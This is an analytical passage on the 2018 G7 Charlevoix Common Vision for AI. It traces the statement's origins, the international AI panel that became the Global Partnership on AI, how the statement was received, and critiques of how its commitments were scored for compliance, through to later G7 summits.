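*Skills for the Modern Economy* (2018) addressed the subject from which the Common Vision had grown. Its authors, Giorgio Metta, Massimo Maresca, Giuseppe Attardi, Salima Benhamou and Nicolas Vayatis, came from Italian and French institutions. They argue that a job is a collection of tasks and that AI affects these tasks differently, so asking only how many jobs will disappear is misleading.

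Some tasks are new. Round-the-clock health monitoring, for example, was previously too expensive or time-consuming, so a machine that does it takes no one's work. Other tasks, such as driving a lorry on a motorway, pass from people to machines. In a third group, which includes medical diagnosis, AI advises but a person still decides, either because the technology is not good enough or because the public or the law requires a human. A McKinsey study of 820 roles found that automation could completely take over fewer than 5% of jobs, but about 30% of the tasks in 60% of jobs.

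Even workers who keep their jobs may find them harder. If software answers the simple questions in a call centre, the staff are left with the difficult customers all day. They may become more skilled, but the authors warn of more intense work and even "professional cognitive exhaustion". In other workplaces, AI may do the complex part and reduce people to carrying out its instructions. The outcome depends largely on how employers organise the work.

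The paper recommends training at four levels. Governments would fund universities and joint international research centres for AI specialists, and design courses for experts in fields such as medicine who know little about AI. Schools would introduce new programmes, and the general public would learn to understand data better. Workers who change occupation would take short modules that add to their existing qualifications, so that a driver, for example, would not have to start a whole new course. The paper also recommends support for research and small companies, and open access to AI software and data.

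These proposals add detail to commitments 3 and 8, which promise retraining without describing it. They do less to address the authors' warnings, since training will not stop an employer from making a job more exhausting or more closely controlled. The authors also prefer to plan for a gradual transition, although they admit that a safe and affordable driverless lorry could quickly cause serious problems. They were confident partly because AI was limited in 2018, when developers had to laboriously tailor each application to a single problem. General-purpose models have since removed much of that obstacle.

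### The International Panel on AI

Trudeau and the French digital secretary, Mounir Mahjoubi, announced the International Panel on AI at the conference. *Canada and France plan an international panel for ethical AI* (McIntyre, 2018) reported the announcement the next day. Some later accounts name the wrong French minister. For example, the Government of Canada's *Le gouvernement du Canada et le gouvernement du Québec annoncent la création* credits Cédric O, who took over the post only in 2019.

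The panel was the study group that Canada and France had proposed on 7 June. In the Prime Minister of Canada's transcript, *PM Trudeau announces investment in AI to create over 16,000 jobs*, Trudeau invites the other G7 members, the OECD and the United Nations to join. Mahjoubi expected both G7 and EU countries to take part, according to Engadget's *Canada and France will explore AI ethics with an international panel* (2018).

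According to the mandate on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel's mission is to support and guide "the responsible adoption of AI". The panel would bring together scientists, companies, civil society, international organisations and governments. It would write reports and assessments at its members' request, set up working groups, follow the work of bodies such as the OECD and the United Nations, and look for gaps in that work. Possible subjects included access to data, privacy, trust, the future of work, law and human rights. The mandate names the Canada–France statement as its background and does not mention the Common Vision.

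Canada and France modelled the panel on the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), according to WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*. The IPCC assesses published research so that governments can start from a shared account of the evidence. The AI panel's reports were meant to serve a similar purpose, but its subject was much less well defined. Climate scientists can measure warming, but what counts as responsible AI is partly a question of values. The AI panel's mission also included advancing the adoption of a technology, while the IPCC is supposed to inform policy without recommending any.

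In June, Canada and France wanted the group to work independently, but the December mandate does not mention independence and lets the members request the reports. In August 2019, Nature published *International AI ethics panel must be independent*, which called for protecting the group from undue influence.

In May 2019, Canada and France presented a draft declaration on how the panel would be organised, and several countries formally expressed interest in joining, according to Global Government Forum's *French and Canadians to launch global panel on ethical AI*. The panel then became the Global Partnership on AI, which 15 founding members launched in June 2020. They included the United States, although WIRED had reported American opposition to the plan that January. The OECD hosted the partnership's secretariat from the start, and in 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's work on AI.

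## How the statement was received and whether governments kept to it

The Common Vision attracted little attention when it came out, largely because President Trump and Justin Trudeau were quarrelling over tariffs. Two days after the summit, Ermert (2018), in *IP, AI, Health Commitments Mere Footnotes In Quarrel Between G6 And Trump*, wrote that Trump's tweet had nearly turned the communiqué into a footnote. Ermert called the AI goals "rather lofty", and the article's passage on AI mostly quoted commitment 12, on open markets. Digital Watch's *G7 leaders agree on a common vision for the future of AI* briefly listed seven commitments without comment, leaving out those on open markets and the involvement of women.

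The summit's supporters also focused on subjects other than AI. Kirton (2018), in *The G7's Significant Substantive Success at the 2018 Charlevoix Summit*, gave the meeting a B+ the day after the summit and cited successes including $3.8 billion for girls' education, $3 billion for women's economic empowerment and a pledge on ocean plastics. AI appears only in a word count, where the Common Vision makes up 6% of the summit's documents. Trudeau also highlighted girls' education at the closing news conference.

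The warmest response came from Elissa Strome, who ran Canada's national AI research strategy at CIFAR. Interviewed in *G7 leaders commit to STI concerns* (Silva, 2018), Strome was pleased that the leaders had echoed many of the issues researchers thought important, and that the other members now agreed with Canada and France about them. The federal government funded Strome's programme, so this approval came from within the host country's own AI effort.

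Silva also reported that, before the summit, the G7 countries' science academies had recommended oversight of internet providers and social media companies, measures to prevent private monopolies in the digital economy, and machine learning that non-specialists could interpret. The Common Vision included none of these recommendations.

Published reactions from industry and civil society are hard to find. In March, CCIA's *Tech Industry Offers Joint Statement Ahead Of G7 Meeting On Future Jobs* (2018) had urged the G7 to enable innovation in AI for the sake of economic growth. The technology associations behind it may have been satisfied with the result in June, or may not have thought it worth a public response.

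### What Trump withdrew from

Trump left La Malbaie on the morning of 9 June, before the summit ended. Shortly after seven that evening, about two hours after the communiqué appeared, he tweeted that he had "instructed our U.S. Reps not to endorse the Communique", citing Trudeau's remarks at the closing news conference and Canada's tariffs. He did not mention any other document. The Congressional Research Service's *The G-7 Summit in Charlevoix, Canada* (2018) likewise describes a withdrawal from the eight-page communiqué.

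CTV News' *Trump bashes Trudeau as very dishonest and weak as G7 agreement crumbles* reported that all seven countries had agreed to the statement on AI. Ermert attributed it to the "G6", apparently by mistake. The Charlevoix documents usually made clear when members had stayed out of a commitment. The promise to implement the Paris climate agreement names the six countries that made it, along with the European Union. The United States and Japan did not join the plastics charter. The Common Vision was issued in the name of "the Leaders of the G7", with no exceptions.

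The American government also had a reason to like the text. In commitment 12, the leaders criticise forced technology transfer, which the United States had recently challenged at the World Trade Organization.

The United States probably remained a party to the AI statement. By Boehm's account, Canada already knew that Trump had disowned the communiqué when it published the Common Vision on behalf of all seven members. Boehm also recalled that Trump asked to remove his signature. That request is the one piece of evidence against this reading, since it could have covered the AI statement too, but the leaders had signed neither text.

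Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, goes further and writes that Trump was "fully on board", but offers no evidence of Trump's own view. Kirton wrote the paper for a discussion that Amazon Web Services helped to organise, and uses it to argue for Canadian leadership on AI. There is good evidence that Trump accepted the text, but not that he was enthusiastic about it.

The Trump administration later showed little interest in claiming credit for the Common Vision. A White House list of its international work on AI cited the ministers' meetings of 2017 and 2018 but not the Common Vision. It described the OECD's AI principles of May 2019 as the first common AI principles to which the United States and like-minded democracies had committed. Officials may have seen the Common Vision as a set of policy promises rather than principles. The list also concentrates on meetings where American officials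 had led the delegation, which may help explain the omission.

### The dispute over non-binding texts

Mike Callaghan, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, thought Trump might have done summits a service. He argued that if leaders pretend to agree, people have less reason to believe their other commitments. He was criticizing the communiqué, and there was no similar public dispute over the AI statement. But his criticism partly applies to the AI statement too, because the leaders agreed on words such as "human-centric" and "unjustified" without settling what they meant. A government that wanted strict data protection and one that wanted few rules could both endorse the text and change nothing.

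Others doubted whether the G7 still mattered. The Congressional Research Service noted that G7 members' share of the world economy had fallen from about 50% in the 1980s to 30%, and that the larger G20 had become the main forum for economic cooperation. Some observers still expected the G7 to remain useful, because its disagreements in 2018 were over specific issues.

The case for voluntary agreements is that governments may accept them when they would refuse a treaty, and may later use them in their own rules. *The G7 and AI Governance* (Maremonti, 2024) gives examples from the Hiroshima AI process, which the G7 began in 2023. An American executive order and Japan's guidance on AI included principles from the process, and EU officials said it had informed the drafting of the EU's AI Act.

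da Mota, Hall and Osborne (2025), in *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7*, also defend the Hiroshima work, particularly its code of conduct and the questionnaire on which AI companies report how they manage risks. They argue that no other transparency scheme had comparable support from governments and companies, especially American ones. But nobody evaluates the answers, so a company can submit false information or describe poor practices and still receive recognition. They want governments to make reporting compulsory and a council to review what companies submit.

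This defence does not apply as easily to the Common Vision. The Hiroshima code lists eleven actions for AI developers, so people can ask a company whether it has taken them. The 2018 statement contains nothing that specific. It may have made later agreements easier to reach, but that is much harder to demonstrate than that a law borrowed a principle.

### Counting and scoring the commitments

The G7 Research Group divided the twelve commitments unevenly into 23. It counted commitment 4 three times, once each for women, underrepresented populations and marginalised individuals. It counted commitment 12 once, although that commitment covers data flows, technology transfer, data localisation, source code and intellectual property. It did not count the promise to promote human-centric AI separately, only the five methods listed under it.

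Kirton counts 24 AI commitments for the whole summit but lists only the 23 from the Common Vision. Scott counts 23 in a later article from the same research group, *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*.

For each commitment that the group selects, analysts give every member, including the European Union, a score of +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or −1 for none. They average the scores and convert the result to a percentage:

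percentage = (average score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

An average of +0.50 therefore becomes 75%, but this does not mean that governments did three quarters of what they promised. The same score could come from four members complying fully and four partially, or from six complying fully and two doing nothing. A member that complied only partially with every commitment would receive 50%.

The group rates only a small share of what leaders promise. The *2018 Charlevoix G7 Interim Compliance Report* (Hou, Tops and Ou, 2019) covered 20 of the summit's 315 commitments, and the final report that August covered the same 20. *The G7 from Charlevoix to Biarritz* (Emorine, 2020) added five that matched the French presidency's priorities. None of the 25 came from the AI statement.

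Kirton now lists a score of 75% for one AI commitment, the part of commitment 8 on workforce development and reskilling. The listing gives no scores for individual members, no supporting evidence and no reference to a published assessment. A working note beside the other part of commitment 8 shows that it was assigned to an analyst in January 2025 with a two-week deadline. The reskilling score may date from about the same time, more than six years after the summit. Until the group shows how it arrived at the score, the 75% is weak evidence that governments kept this promise.

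The score is one of only four used to calculate the G7's average compliance with its AI commitments. Kirton reports that average as 92%, against 78% for all subjects. The four scores cover one commitment each from 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2023, and are 75%, 100%, 94% and 100%, for an average of 92.25%.

The three high scores are for promises that required little. In 2019 the leaders said they would keep exploring ways to advance their work on AI. In 2021 they aimed to rally partners around a human-centric approach before a conference in Paris, and in 2023 they asked ministers to set up the Hiroshima process. Governments could keep most of these promises by holding meetings. Reskilling workers takes more than meetings, and the score for that promise is below the G7's general average.

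Kirton concludes from the 92% that what leaders promise at summits, "their governments then do back home". Four ratings are too few to support that conclusion, since by Kirton's own count the leaders made 57 AI commitments between 2018 and 2024. The table also has no score for 2024, although the G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) had included an AI assessment six months earlier.

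### Related promises, and the limits of the scores

Analysts rated compliance with several promises in the communiqué that overlap with the AI statement. The *2018 Charlevoix G7 Final Compliance Report* (Hou, Tops and Ou, 2019) gives the final scores for skills and for trade rules.

| Promise | Document | Rated by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and education for all workers | Communiqué | Hou and colleagues | 100% |
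| A culture of lifelong learning | Communiqué | Emorine | 88% |
| Workforce development and reskilling | Common Vision | Kirton | 75% |
| Trade rules, including on forced technology transfer | Communiqué | Hou and colleagues | 75% (56% at the interim stage) |

The first three promises concern much the same policies, yet their scores range from 75% to 100%. The first two ratings even cover the same period, from June 2018 to July 2019. Italy and Japan complied fully on skills but only partially on lifelong learning. The scores evidently depend a good deal on which sentence the analysts choose and how they interpret it.

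The perfect score for skills shows a more serious problem. The leaders had promised access to training for "all workers". For Canada, Hou and colleagues first cite 2.8 million Canadian dollars for labour market information in the trucking industry, which the government announced five days after the summit. They then cite an agreement of 27 June that gave Alberta over $1.7 billion for training over six years. The government expected it to help about 124,000 more workers in the province than before, a substantial number but far from all workers.

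It is very unlikely that Canada and Alberta negotiated a six-year agreement in 18 days because of a sentence in a communiqué. The analysts count relevant action taken after a summit without asking whether the government would have acted anyway. To find out, they would need evidence such as a budget paper or internal memo in which the government gave the G7 promise as a reason. They could also compare a government's policy before and after the summit, or compare G7 members with similar countries outside the group.

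The scores depend on public information and media reports, so a government that publicises its programmes well may look more compliant than one that does not. They are also a weak measure of results, since a training scheme can count towards compliance before anyone knows whether its graduates found work.

The trade score is an even worse substitute for a rating of commitment 12. It rose from 56% to 75% because Italy and Japan moved from partial to full compliance and the United Kingdom from none to partial. The United States stayed at −1, even though it had pressed the complaint about forced technology transfer. The promise was to "work together" on trade rules, so a country that pursues the same aim alone can fail to comply.

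Canada received a score of 0. The evidence Hou and colleagues cite includes complaints from experts that the new North American trade agreement weakened governments' ability to require data localisation. However, someone rating commitment 12, in which the leaders oppose unjustified localisation, could count this in Canada's favour.

### The Common Vision and later G7 summits

G7 leaders made only two AI commitments in the four years after the statement, one in 2019 and one in 2021. Much of the work moved to the Global Partnership on AI and to the OECD, whose principles the G20 adopted in June 2019.

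The G7 returned to AI in 2023, when Japan held the presidency and the leaders started the Hiroshima process to discuss generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. That October the G7 issued eleven guiding principles and the code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Maremonti calls the principles the G7's most significant normative milestone on AI and says they introduced transparency at the G7 level, although the leaders had already promised to foster initiatives on transparency in commitment 6 of the Common Vision, five years earlier. The mistake suggests that even people who study the G7 barely remembered the Common Vision.

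In 2024 the leaders made 25 AI commitments at their summit in Apulia, Italy, and the OECD began piloting the reporting questionnaire that July. Maremonti thought cooperation with bodies such as the OECD could give the work some continuity from one presidency to the next.

The next G7 summit Canada hosted, at Kananaskis in 2025, produced a statement called *AI for Prosperity*. Kirton counts 47 commitments in it and sees a deliberate shift from the risks of AI to its rewards. In Kirton's analysis, 21 of the 24 Charlevoix commitments (88%) deal with risks, but only 8 of the 47 from Kananaskis (17%) recognise any. Kirton marks each of the eight but does not say which 21 Charlevoix commitments deal with risks.

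The wording of the Common Vision supports a figure smaller than 21. About 11 of its 23 listed commitments name a danger or a safeguard, such as privacy, security, bias, safety or human intervention. The count reaches 21 only if it also includes everything on training, public trust, the involvement of women and other groups, and open markets. That leaves out only the promotion of AI in smaller companies and the investment meant to help caregivers.

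Kirton was stricter about what counted as dealing with risks in the 2025 statement. He excluded promises to build consumer trust in AI and to encourage girls into science, but included promises to prepare workers for AI and to respect personal data. By that standard, about 14 of the 23 commitments from 2018 (roughly 60%) deal with risks. The shift Kirton describes is therefore real, but the comparison of 88% with 17% exaggerates it. The decline in attention to gender equality is easier to verify because Kirton labels those commitments in both texts, with eight in 2018 and one in 2025.

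G7 leaders reused some of the 2018 language in 2025, in the *Kananaskis Common Vision for the Future of Quantum Technologies*. Both statements support "an open and fair market environment" and participation by "creators, stakeholders, leaders and decision-makers at all stages". The second phrase referred to women, underrepresented populations and marginalised individuals in 2018, and to "all stakeholders" in 2025.

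The leaders also gave more attention in 2025 to how governments would carry out their promises. The Kananaskis statement included a roadmap for the use of AI by smaller companies, which had been the subject of commitment 7 in 2018. In December 2025, the G7 (2025) published a list of what members were doing about it. Canada's entry includes $174 million over three years for programmes to help smaller companies adopt AI and to bring research to market. The list makes the promise easier to check, but it combines existing programmes with planned ones, so readers cannot tell from it how much difference the roadmap made.

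France held the G7 presidency in 2026. Before the Évian summit that June, Scott expected the leaders to focus on AI safety and stronger international governance, which would bring them closer to the concerns of 2018. Scott recommended that they require compatible reporting systems for high-risk AI and hold ministerial meetings on the subject to improve compliance. The United States is due to take over in 2027.
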